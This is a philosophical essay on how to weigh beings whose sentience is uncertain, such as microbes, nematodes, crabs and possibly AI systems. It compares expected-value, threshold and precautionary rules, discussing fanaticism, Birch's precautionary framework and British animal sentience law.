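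Large numbers of microbes do not make the gamble safer, because their chances of being sentient are not independent. An insurance company with a million independent policies can be nearly sure of its total losses. But whatever makes one bacterium sentient probably makes the others sentient too, so if the chance is one in a billion, the likely outcome is that none of them feels anything, and a human life given up for their sake would almost certainly be lost for no benefit.

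A single being can have the same effect if it is large enough. Suppose a rescue team can either save a trapped climber or stop an explosion that will destroy a mountain. Someone has a theory on which the mountain is one enormous mind, with two quadrillion times the welfare capacity of a human. We think the theory is almost certainly nonsense and give it a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. The weights are:

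- the climber: 1 × 1 = 1
- the mountain: 10<sup>−15</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2

If the mountain and the climber would each lose everything, then under the no-threshold rule the team should save the mountain and let the climber die. Cutting our credence that the mountain is sentient to one in a quintillion would reverse the verdict, because the mountain's weight would fall to 0.002. But if the theory posited a mind a thousand times larger, the team should again save the mountain. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh a certain, moderate one.

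One reply is that our credence should fall as the claimed mind gets larger. If a mind a thousand times larger is also more than a thousand times less likely, enlarging it does not increase its expected value. This is a sensible response to people who invent enormous minds. But the climber's life still depends on whether p is one in a quadrillion or one in a quintillion, and no method of estimating sentience can distinguish the two.

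### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that we should accept verdicts like the one in the mountain case, because every way of avoiding them is worse. Most people instead take that case as proof that something has gone wrong. His main example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. The second will use it for speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

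Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. In the mountain case, ε is our credence that the mountain is sentient and v is the value of the climber's life. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a version that also covers bad outcomes, on which, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. The claim about bad outcomes matters for uncertain sentience because the worry there is usually about suffering.

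The obvious objection is that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson answers that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we are inclined to treat even 1% as zero, our feeling that one in a quadrillion is zero may be unreliable too. This weakens the objection, but I doubt it removes it. People easily see the jurors' mistake once someone points it out, but many still find the mountain verdict absurd after going through the arithmetic.

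Wilkinson credits his first positive argument for fanaticism to Nick Beckstead. Most of us would prefer a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives to saving one life for certain. We would then accept another very slight cut in the probability in return for vastly more lives, and so on. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 34.5 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a quadrillion. If each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, as fanaticism claims.

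Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turned this argument into a three-way choice in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021). We can accept every swap and so accept the fanatical gamble, which they call recklessness. We can refuse a swap, passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timidity. Or we can deny that betterness is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. All three are unattractive, but every theory of how to value risky options must accept at least one.

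Someone who ignores small chances accepts timidity. At some point in the series, the probability drops from just above the cutoff to just below it, and no number of lives can make up for the difference. Wilkinson concedes that a person might find this easier to accept than fanaticism, so he adds arguments meant to show that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than it seems to.

One argument concerns scale. It would be odd if multiplying every value in a choice by the same number, while leaving the probabilities alone, changed which option was better. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either accept such changes in ranking or let their rankings depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability.

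Another argument goes back to Derek Parfit's example of ancient Egypt. A common way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much value can count, so that each extra good life adds less as the total approaches the cap. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how much value the world already contains, including how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though nothing we do now can affect them. Similarly, a government deciding what to do about nematodes might first have to find out how much the dinosaurs suffered. Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument, which Russell describes as one from strange dependence on space and time. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism will often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

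These are serious drawbacks, but they belong to a general theory of risk, and a person can reasonably find them easier to accept than letting the climber die. There may also be a position in between. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics should prefer permissivism, the view that some options are not ranked against each other. A permissivist's preferences are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Presumably the rescue team could then save the climber without claiming that this was the better choice.

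In Dyson's Wager, Wilkinson deliberately uses many separate lives, because someone might hold that a single life can add only a limited amount of value to the world. Anyone who holds this can dismiss the mountain. If no being can have more than a million times a human's welfare capacity, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of sentience gives the mountain at most a billionth of a human's weight. But a limit on each being doesn't limit the combined weight of many small ones, so the problem of the microbes remains.

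### Counting soil animals

In online discussions, some effective altruists have tried to follow the rule by including soil animals when they compare how much good charities do. A charity that saves human lives or changes what people eat also changes how much land is farmed, and therefore how many nematodes and mites there are. In some of these calculations, the effect on soil animals is much larger than the effect on the people or farm animals the charity is trying to help, and it determines which charity comes out best.

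One approach assumes that a being's expected weight, p × w, is proportional to its number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a nematode about 300, so roughly 290 million nematodes have the same expected weight as one person. A square metre of soil can easily hold a million nematodes. At that density, the nematodes in a plot slightly larger than a tennis court count as much as one person. Sebo cites an estimate that nematodes have more neurons in total than any other kind of animal, so on this assumption their total weight is greater than that of any other kind, including humans.

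Perhaps neuron counts should stand in only for welfare capacity, in which case we still have to multiply by the chance of sentience. If that chance is one in a thousand, the area grows from a tennis court to 29 hectares, which is still small compared with the land that changes in farming can affect.

Another difficulty is that the calculation makes soil animals the most important consideration, but nobody knows whether a nematode's life, if it feels like anything, is good or bad overall. A charity that reduces the number of nematodes is doing a great deal of good if their lives are bad, and enormous harm if they are good. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* raises a similar problem about insects. Sparing the insects that eat crops changes the size and make-up of insect populations in complicated ways, and may lead to more suffering overall.

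Knutsson and Munthe also doubt that large numbers settle the matter. Some people deny that very mild suffering becomes as important as severe suffering when there is enough of it. Others, like the philosopher John Taurek, think numbers do not count at all. Taurek would flip a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty. Precautions also use money and attention that could have gone to beings that are clearly sentient. Knutsson and Munthe think possible insect suffering is a good reason to choose a synthetic tie over a silk one, which requires almost no sacrifice, but a much less convincing reason to replace a lawn with gravel.

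The multiplication itself also has a problem. *Bacteria plants and graded sentience*, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that wagers on the sentience of simple organisms fail for reasons similar to the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle in which the answer depends on which quantity we hold fixed. Suppose a sentient nematode is equally likely to have the same welfare capacity as a human or a billionth of it. If we fix the human's capacity at 1, the nematode's average capacity is about one half. If we fix the nematode's capacity at 1, the human's is either 1 or a billion, which averages about 500 million, so the nematode is worth about one 500-millionth of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of 250 million, although the evidence is the same. Fixing the human's capacity at 1, as the definition of w does, favours the nematode.

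The essay's solution is to treat consciousness as a matter of degree and give plants a very small weight and bacteria a much smaller one. It argues that the exact weights rarely matter, because most actions that would reduce the possible suffering of plants and bacteria would also reduce the suffering of animals. That may be true of most choices, but it is little help when comparing charities that help people but harm soil animals, or the reverse.

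Weighting by neurons does not really follow the no-threshold rule. Plants and bacteria have no neurons, so they get a weight of exactly zero, which amounts to a cutoff. Without that cutoff, nematodes may no longer have the largest total weight. By common estimates, there are a few hundred quintillion nematodes in the world's soils and around 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria on Earth. Bacteria would matter more in total if each had only about one two-billionth of the weight given to a nematode, and we would then have to compare the charities again.

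## Setting a minimum probability: the threshold rule

The threshold rule gives a being no weight if our credence that it is sentient is below t, but doesn't require us to claim that it certainly feels nothing. If t is one in a thousand, the mountain, the electron and the heap of stones all get no weight, and we don't have to work out exactly how improbable it is that each is sentient.

Nematodes are a harder case. At this threshold, someone who gives them a one-in-200 chance of being sentient must count them, while someone who gives them one in 5,000 may leave them out. The rule stops very small probabilities from dominating a decision, but it doesn't limit the effect of population size once animals are counted. A huge population of small animals with a 1% chance each can still outweigh everything else.

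The threshold t is a minimum probability that a being is sentient at all. Philosophers also use the word "threshold" for a minimum degree of some capacity. On many theories, a being has moral status if it is rational or autonomous enough, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* examines thresholds of this kind. Suppose a snail certainly feels faint discomfort but nothing more, and a computer program has a one-in-5,000 chance of feeling as much as a human does. With t at one in a thousand, only the snail counts. A high threshold for the degree of sentience would instead exclude the snail, and would include the program if it turned out to be sentient.

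### The argument for counting beings above the threshold

Sebo and Long argue in steps that we must count beings whose chance is high enough:

1. We have a duty to consider non-negligible risks of harm when we decide what to do.
2. A chance of one in a thousand is non-negligible.
3. We can harm and wrong conscious beings, so if a being has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, there is at least that chance that we can harm or wrong it.
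4. We therefore have a duty to consider whether our actions might harm or wrong it.
5. To have that duty is to have a duty to give the being at least some moral consideration.

People who reject thresholds can accept every step of the argument, because it only identifies beings we must count and leaves open whether we may ignore one with a one-in-2,000 chance of being sentient. Sebo and Long think the true threshold is much lower than one in a thousand, and suggest that one in ten thousand would be more plausible. They cite a catalogue by the philosopher Bradley Monton, which shows that philosophers generally set the threshold for negligible risks between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion, a trillionfold difference.

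### The being or the harm

A being can pass the threshold even when the chance that a particular action harms it does not, as happened with the crab that had a 1% chance of sentience. In Sebo and Long's own example, a being has a one-in-40 chance of having moral standing, and an action has a one-in-40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the action harms anyone is

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600,

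which is below one in a thousand. They say that we might be permitted to ignore this effect. We would still have to check how likely the harm was before ignoring it, and in their view that is already a way of treating the being as having moral standing.

The chance of a felt harm cannot be greater than the chance that the being is sentient. If t is the same for both, a threshold on harm therefore ignores everything that a threshold on the being ignores, and often more. A threshold on harm is also easy to abuse. Suppose a shellfish processor handles a thousand of these animals a day, with a one-in-40 chance of injuring each one. Every handling falls below the threshold. But if the animals are sentient, the processor hurts about 25 of them a day. By judging each handling separately, it ignores a one-in-40 chance of hurting about 25 sentient animals daily.

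Hayley Clatterbuck makes a similar point about seat belts in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. A driver may have a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident on the way to the shops, but the chance of an accident in any one inch of the journey is far smaller. A driver who considered each inch separately would never wear a seat belt. A threshold on the probability of harm therefore has to apply to a whole journey or a whole policy.

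Applying the threshold to each being's probability of sentience avoids this problem, because dividing our actions more finely doesn't change the chance that a crab is sentient. But we can make the same mistake by dividing up the reasons a being might be sentient. Suppose 20 rival theories imply that plants are sentient, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true. Together they give plants a one-in-500 chance of being sentient. Rounding each theory's probability down to zero before adding them would make us treat that chance as zero, so we should add them first and compare the total with t.

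### Reasons to ignore a small chance

The idea of ignoring small chances comes from a gambling puzzle called the St. Petersburg paradox. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to your expected winnings (a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4), so your expected winnings are infinite, although you will probably win $4 or less. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that we solve the paradox by ignoring very improbable outcomes, which is why Monton calls this method Nicolausian discounting.

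In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that in games like this one, people who always maximise expected value will very probably end up poor for no good reason. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

One of his reasons is that we only live once. Clatterbuck gives the example of choosing between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining a million and a loss of 10 otherwise. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value (990.01), and someone who could take it millions of times should do so, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose. This reason also applies to governments and charities when they make decisions about nematodes. They make many decisions and can usually expect their gains and losses to even out, but their decisions about nematodes won't, because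 nematodes, like bacteria, are probably either all sentient or all not.

Monton also thinks that very small probabilities are "amorphous", meaning that we cannot estimate them carefully and precisely. There are too many remote possibilities for us to consider them all. He would rather not have important decisions depend on tiny adjustments to our probabilities. Under the no-threshold rule, such an adjustment could reverse the choice between the climber and the mountain.

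Clatterbuck develops this idea into a defence of rounding down, which means treating a small probability as zero when making a decision, without believing that it is zero. She distinguishes known chances, such as a roulette wheel's 1-in-38 chance of landing on 12, from credences that reflect our ignorance of how the world works. It is hard to justify ignoring a chance that we know precisely, but a credence can be more precise than the evidence behind it. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, we often cannot tell from our evidence whether a remote possibility has a one-in-a-billion chance or no chance. In such cases, she argues, we may sometimes treat the chance as zero.

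Our credence that bacteria are sentient reflects this kind of ignorance, and one of Clatterbuck's examples is helping bacteria or rocks in case panpsychism is true. But for many beings, our evidence is too coarse to distinguish even a fairly large chance of sentience from zero. If all we can say about an AI system is that its chance of sentience is between zero and 5%, this defence seems to let us ignore it. It would also make less-studied species easier to exclude.

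Clatterbuck's partial answer is that the number we act on may depend on how bad each mistake would be. If rounding down risks a disaster and rounding up risks only wasting some money, we have strong reasons to round up. Rounding down is more acceptable when mistakes in every direction would be equally serious. Boiling a live mussel will be bad for it if it feels anything, so it is clear which mistake to avoid. But a charity that changes how many nematodes live in a field could do as much harm by counting them as by ignoring them, since their lives may be good or bad.

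### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

Defenders of thresholds disagree about whether the threshold may change from one decision to another. Monton thinks that different people may have different thresholds, but that each person should use the same one every time. Nicholas J. J. Smith (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*) holds that every decision has some probability low enough to ignore, but that this probability may differ between decisions. Clatterbuck allows the threshold to vary with the evidence and with how bad an error would be.

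It seems natural to use a lower threshold when more is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world is worth worrying about, while the same chance of stubbing a toe seems negligible. Sebo and Long, following Monton, reply that we already account for this difference when we weigh the harms. A small chance of stubbing a toe on the couch may not be worth a detour, but it is a good enough reason to take another path that is just as direct.

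Lowering the threshold for larger stakes also undermines the purpose of having one. Suppose a being counts if p is at least 0.0001 divided by its welfare capacity w, which means p × w must be at least 0.0001. The mountain's expected weight was 2, so it passes easily, and the rescue team has to let the climber die after all. Even a threshold that fell more slowly would let in a large enough mind if it kept falling towards zero. Ruling out all such cases requires a minimum threshold that applies however much is at stake.

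### Choosing a figure

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon tried to justify one by observing which risks people ignore. A 56-year-old man who believes he is healthy disregards the chance that he will die within 24 hours, although the odds against it were only 10,189 to 1 according to the mortality tables of the time. Buffon concluded that we may disregard any probability of one in ten thousand or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people may be wrong to ignore such risks. Buffon's example also differs from the case of sentience, because a person who ignores the chance that a crab is sentient puts the crab at risk rather than themselves.

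Monton derives his threshold from his judgement that he would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings, so $50 is the right price for someone who counts the first 50 possibilities and ignores the rest. His threshold must therefore be between one in 2<sup>50</sup> and one in 2<sup>51</sup>, or roughly between one in 1 quadrillion and one in 2 quadrillion.

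At that threshold, the moral circle would be almost as large as with no threshold. The bacterium, at one in a billion, and the electron, at one in 100 million, would count, and the mountain, at one in a quadrillion, would just pass. A threshold chosen to solve a puzzle about gambling may be far too low for someone who wants to exclude bacteria. But if we base the threshold on our judgements about animals, anyone who prefers not to count insects can set t just above their credence that insects are sentient.

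*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* considers and rejects vagueness as a way to defend thresholds on degree. The paper compares these thresholds to the voting age. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young to vote and that no one should have to wait until 30, so the dispute is only about the ages in between. The paper objects that a vague zone has boundaries that are just as hard to justify, and that vagueness is less acceptable when a lot depends on the answer. Both objections apply equally to a threshold on probability, where someone might say that a 1% chance of sentience clearly counts, that one in a quintillion clearly does not, and that there is no exact point where the change occurs.

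The epistemic defence bases the threshold on the limits of our evidence, although Clatterbuck admits that how uncertain we must be before rounding down is still somewhat arbitrary. Sebo and Long avoid this problem by setting a high threshold. Anyone who prefers a lower one must also count every being that passes Sebo and Long's, so their argument does not depend on the exact threshold. To exclude a being with equal confidence, we would have to show that it falls below the lowest threshold a reasonable person might use. If a being falls between the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds, whether we count it depends on which threshold we choose.

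### The jump at the threshold

Suppose a farm has a million jellyfish, each with a welfare capacity of 0.01, and the threshold is 0.1%. A new study raises our credence that jellyfish are sentient from 0.09% to 0.11%. The table shows their combined weight, with one human as the unit.

| | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule with threshold | 0 | 10,000 |
| Expected-value rule with threshold | 0 | 11 |
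| Expected-value rule without threshold | 9 | 11 |

It is hard to believe that such a small change in the evidence should take jellyfish from not mattering at all to mattering as much as 10,000 people.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* proposes that if nobody can justify putting a threshold on degree at exactly one point, crossing it should make only a moderate difference, and any large difference between two beings should come mainly from how far they are from the threshold. Applied to probabilities, this favours the expected-value rule, which gives nearly the same weight to two jellyfish-like animals whose probabilities of sentience are just above and just below t, and far more to an animal that is almost certainly sentient. The precautionary rule treats a 0.11% chance the same as a 99% chance, and quite differently from a 0.09% chance.

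Someone who favours precaution could increase a being's weight gradually, from nothing at a 0.1% probability of sentience to full weight at 10%. But beings in that range would then get only partial weight because we are unsure about them, which the precautionary rule is supposed to prevent. Birch replaces the number with a judgement about the evidence, but the weight still jumps from none to full.

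The threshold rule gives zero weight to every being whose probability of sentience is below the threshold. Say a gardener can choose between two treatments that cost the same and work equally well. One kills organisms with a one-in-2,000 chance of being sentient, and the other kills the same number of organisms with a one-in-a-billion chance. She should choose the second because it is less likely to hurt anything, but if both probabilities are below the threshold, the rule gives her no reason to.

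Clatterbuck raises a similar problem about two free missile launchers with different, tiny chances of success. She answers that rounding down in one decision doesn't commit us to rounding down in another, so we can use the small probabilities when we need them to compare options. A critic will ask why the gardener may consult these probabilities when both treatments cost the same, but not when the safer one costs a penny more. Clatterbuck can reply that small probabilities are sometimes good enough for ranking two organisms but not for deciding what either is worth in money. That is plausible if we have better evidence about which organism is more likely to be sentient than about how likely either is to be sentient.

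Someone who excludes a possibility will also not take any bet on it, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. Similarly, a research funder who excluded the possibility that nematodes are sentient would see no point in paying for a study to find out, and might never discover that excluding them was a mistake. The threshold rule is safer if it applies only to the weight of a being's interests, so that funders can still use their actual credence in its sentience when they choose what to study.

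### How exclusions add up

How serious it is that ignored chances add up depends on how they are related. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of organism, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of being sentient. With t at one in a thousand, we exclude every one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one kind is sentient is

1 − (1,999/2,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 99.3%,

so we are almost certain to have excluded something sentient.

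However, the chances may not be independent. They could all depend on the same question, such as whether consciousness requires a brain, so that either every kind is sentient or none is. The probability that we have excluded anything sentient is then only one in 2,000. The chances are probably partly dependent. For example, there might be a one-in-50 chance that some permissive theory of consciousness is true and, if it is, an independent one-in-40 chance that each kind is sentient.

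| How the chances are related | Probability that at least one kind is sentient | Average number of sentient kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.3% | 5 |
| Dependent on one theory, then independent | 2% | 5 |
| All or nothing | 0.05% | 5 |

The last column is the same in every row because a mistake becomes proportionally larger as it becomes less likely. Closely linked chances can therefore reassure someone who cares mainly about the probability of having made a mistake, but not someone who cares about how much suffering we ignore on average.

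Rethink Priorities discusses an example from the philosopher Chappell in which ignoring small chances leads to disaster. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth, and a billion people can each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, even though firing all the missiles would have about a 63% chance of deflecting the asteroid. One reply, from Kosonen, is that people should assess their choices together, and that nobody should ignore a small chance if the combined chance is above the threshold.

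For sentience, this means testing the 10,000 kinds as a group. If their chances are independent, the group passes easily, but we must still decide how much weight its members get. The precautionary rule treats all 10,000 kinds as certainly sentient, although on average only five are. The expected-value rule gives each kind one two-thousandth of its full weight, for a total weight of five kinds. Group testing therefore works much better with the expected-value rule than with the precautionary rule.

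We could also use tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from mild to extreme and ignores only the extremes whose combined probability is below the threshold. This method can handle a game described by Pruss (2022) in *How to discount small probabilities*, in which you receive a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Every possible result has a probability below the threshold, but the game is clearly worth playing. For the 10,000 kinds, the outcomes are the possible numbers of sentient kinds. If the chances are independent, there is about a 0.2% chance that at least 13 kinds are sentient and about a 0.07% chance that at least 14 are. With t at 0.1%, we ignore only the possibility that more than 13 are sentient, and the group keeps almost all of its average weight. If instead either all the kinds are sentient or none are, the chance that any are sentient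 is 0.05%, so we may ignore them all.

This result is attractive, but it means that whether a being counts depends on which other beings the decision affects. A nematode with a one-in-2,000 chance would get no weight in a decision that affected only nematodes, but some weight in one that also affected thousands of other unlikely candidates. Assessing enough unrelated candidates together would also give weight to many beings the threshold was meant to exclude. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises a related objection. Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which to keep, and on one side of the dilemma, that procedure leads back to fanaticism.

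## Treating possibly sentient beings as sentient: the precautionary rule

Suppose a farm raises a billion crickets, each with 0.001 of a human's welfare capacity if it is sentient, and our credence that crickets are sentient is above whatever threshold we use. The precautionary rule gives them the same total weight as a million people, whether that credence is 2% or 98%.

This is precaution in Sebo's sense. Birch also calls his approach precautionary, but his proposal for insect farms is much milder. Farmers would need a licence and have to follow a welfare code. Under both versions, uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring the crickets, but only Sebo's gives them full weight. Birch told 80,000 Hours that "err on the side of caution" is a very vague slogan, because it can describe anything from the tiniest gesture to a dramatic change in how we live.

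### Birch's two steps

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. In 1992 the United Nations declared that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) applies the principle to serious harm to animal welfare instead of environmental damage. He splits it into a rule about evidence and a rule about action.

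The rule about evidence sets a deliberately low bar. If a sound experiment finds one credible indicator of sentience in one species, such as learning to give itself painkillers, lawmakers should treat the whole order as sentient. There are about 15,000 species of decapod crustaceans, and researchers have looked for sentience in only a handful, so testing each species first would take far too long. The rule about action is to bring every order that clears the bar under animal protection law. Birch argues that we should then stop asking whether the harm is worth preventing given our other goals, and ask only how to prevent it most cost-effectively. Science and policy move slowly, and weighing the harm against other goals again would delay protection further.

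He rejects the more extreme policy of presuming that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise. Nobody could prove otherwise, so research would become almost irrelevant to the law. The policy would also protect fruit flies and nematodes, which biomedical researchers use in large numbers.

Commentators disagreed about whether Birch's standard of evidence was too low or too high. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, thought it so low that evidence meeting it might not support any action. Browning worried that it was too high and would exclude many of the animals precaution is meant to protect. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), Birch changed both rules. He let protection extend to untested related orders, and accepted that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection.

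Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, develops this into a framework that also covers humans and machines. A being is a sentience candidate only if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to identify what might harm it and design precautions. A being that falls short is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

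Three principles connect these categories to action:

1. We ought at least to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if our precautions are less than proportionate.
2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
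3. Informed and inclusive democratic processes, such as citizens' panels, should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit the decision as evidence changes.

To judge whether a precaution is proportionate, Birch proposes four tests, which he calls the PARC tests:

- Permissibility in principle: the precaution must not be something we should never do, such as violating people's basic rights.
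- Adequacy: it must reduce the risk enough.
- Reasonable necessity: it must not cost or restrict more than it needs to.
- Consistency: it must fit with how we respond to comparable risks.

For example, a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning them first doesn't violate anyone's basic rights. If stunning works, the ban prevents most of the suffering involved in dying, and it restricts cooks much less than a ban on eating crabs would. It is also consistent with the general practice of stunning cattle and pigs before slaughter. The tests don't require anyone to put a number on the chance that crabs are sentient.

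The table gives some of the precautions that Birch puts forward, as proposals for public debate.

| Being | Proposed precaution |
|---|---|
| Patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury | Treat apparent signs of pain as pain, and give pain relief |
| Human fetuses from the start of the second trimester | Consider anaesthesia and pain relief during fetal surgery |
| Neural organoids (human brain tissue grown in a laboratory) with a functioning brainstem | Consider banning the creation of that type, and require ethical review of any research that continues |
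| Crabs, lobsters and most of their relatives | Ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong or intensify suffering |
| Adult insects | License farms and require a welfare code |
| AI systems that have learned to reproduce features linked to consciousness | License companies whose work might create them |

All adult vertebrates, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are also candidates. Nematodes, spiders, snails, insect larvae and one suborder of prawns are investigation priorities. Plants are neither candidates nor investigation priorities.

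Adult fruit flies are therefore now candidates, although Birch used them in 2017 to argue against presuming sentience. He can include them more easily in the later framework because being a candidate doesn't entitle an animal to any fixed level of protection. People still consider the burden on medical research when they decide which precautions are proportionate.

The entry test depends heavily on judgement. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Birch puts the most weight on signs that an animal represents risks and opportunities and compares their value. A hermit crab given an electric shock, for example, weighs the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell it would have to abandon. They reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything. Birch also excludes insect larvae because a brain region called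 the central complex is not fully developed in them, but several leading theories connect consciousness with networks in the brain rather than with any particular region. Birch accepts that a different panel of experts could easily disagree with him about insects.

Birch's critics disagree about how he deals with biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read him as dismissing it as too speculative. Lakhany, in a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, reads him as accepting it as a reasonable view but still excluding plants and single-celled organisms, by demanding evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Lakhany argues that Birch must either count every living thing as a candidate, which would give no guidance, or take sides on what consciousness is. This is a fair objection to any claim of complete neutrality, but a policy framework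 doesn't need to be completely neutral. The second condition for being a candidate also gives Birch a separate reason to exclude plants, because even if an oak might feel something, we have almost no idea what would hurt it.

### Crabs and lobsters in British law

Britain has applied this approach to crabs and lobsters. The government's bill on animal sentience originally covered only vertebrates. After Birch's working group published its review in November 2021, the government added cephalopods and decapod crustaceans. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) cites the Act as proof that precautionary reasoning can lead to enforceable policy.

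However, the Act enforces only a duty to consider animal welfare. Its Animal Sentience Committee can report on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and the government must answer each report in Parliament within three months. This duty is close to Birch's second principle, which makes it negligent not to consider precautions. The Act doesn't specify how much weight ministers must give a crab's welfare, and a minister who has considered it may still choose a policy that harms the crab.

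The Act also did not make it a crime to boil a lobster alive. The main law against cruelty in England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, protects vertebrates, and the 2022 Act did not extend it. The review had recommended against boiling these animals alive where they could be stunned first. In December 2025, four years after recognising that these animals might suffer, the government stated in its animal welfare strategy for England that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill crustaceans, and it promised guidance. Guidance is still weaker than the explicit ban that Birch considers proportionate.

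The Act's list of animals differs slightly from the one in Birch's book. The Act covers every decapod, including the prawns that Birch lists only as an investigation priority. It leaves out insects, although Birch considers adult insects sentience candidates. People kill far more insects than lobsters, and protecting insects would affect farming, pest control and research.

### How much more than expected value?

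Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious and gave her a breathing tube and a feeding tube without explaining either. When she could communicate again, she said she had been frightened and in pain, and had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

The case supports treating unresponsive patients as if they might be conscious. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this doesn't require a special precautionary rule. Even a small chance that the patient was conscious, multiplied by so much suffering, would outweigh the downsides of sedating her. Similarly, paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 seems cautious, but anyone who maximises expected value would also pay, because the expected loss is 10.

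They propose a stricter test, under which a rule is distinctively precautionary only if it sometimes requires us to avoid the worst outcome even though doing so has a lower expected value than an alternative. A rule that requires us to give up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 passes this test, because the expected loss is only 5.

The measure passes easily under the precautionary rule, which treats the loss of 500 as certain and so supports paying up to 500 to prevent it. If p is the probability that a being is sentient, the most we would pay under this rule is 1/p times the most we would pay under the expected-value rule. The precautionary rule therefore adds the most caution for the beings least likely to be sentient. It raises the limit by only about 11% for a being that is 90% likely to be sentient, but multiplies it by 100 at 1% and by 1,000 at 0.1%.

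Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear whether Birch's approach passes their test. Birch's 2017 instruction not to weigh costs against benefits once an animal has met the threshold suggests that it does. But the later requirement that precautions be proportionate to the risk is compatible with ordinary expected-value reasoning, at least if "risk" includes how likely the harm is.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maxim* that the best justification for precaution is that it maximises expected welfare. He thinks we should be more cautious where the benefits of caution are large relative to the costs. If a measure costs little or nothing, we should adopt it even for species with only a small chance of being sentient. Suppose stunning an animal costs 1 unit and would spare it 200 units of suffering if it is sentient.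 Stunning is then worthwhile if the animal's chance of being sentient is above 0.5%. An equally effective method that costs a tenth as much is worthwhile above 0.05%.

Weighing expected benefits against burdens accounts for most of the precautions people find reasonable, including anaesthetising insects and giving pain relief to unresponsive patients. To justify going further, a defender of strict precaution needs a case where we should take a precaution even though its expected benefit is clearly smaller than its burden.

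One possible reason for a precautionary rule is that we can't always estimate the probability or the harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that we might need such a rule if we had no numbers, but they think rough ranges are often enough, as in Bainbridge's case. If a machine's chance of sentience could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, the range may be too wide to decide how to treat it, while the precautionary rule still gives an answer.

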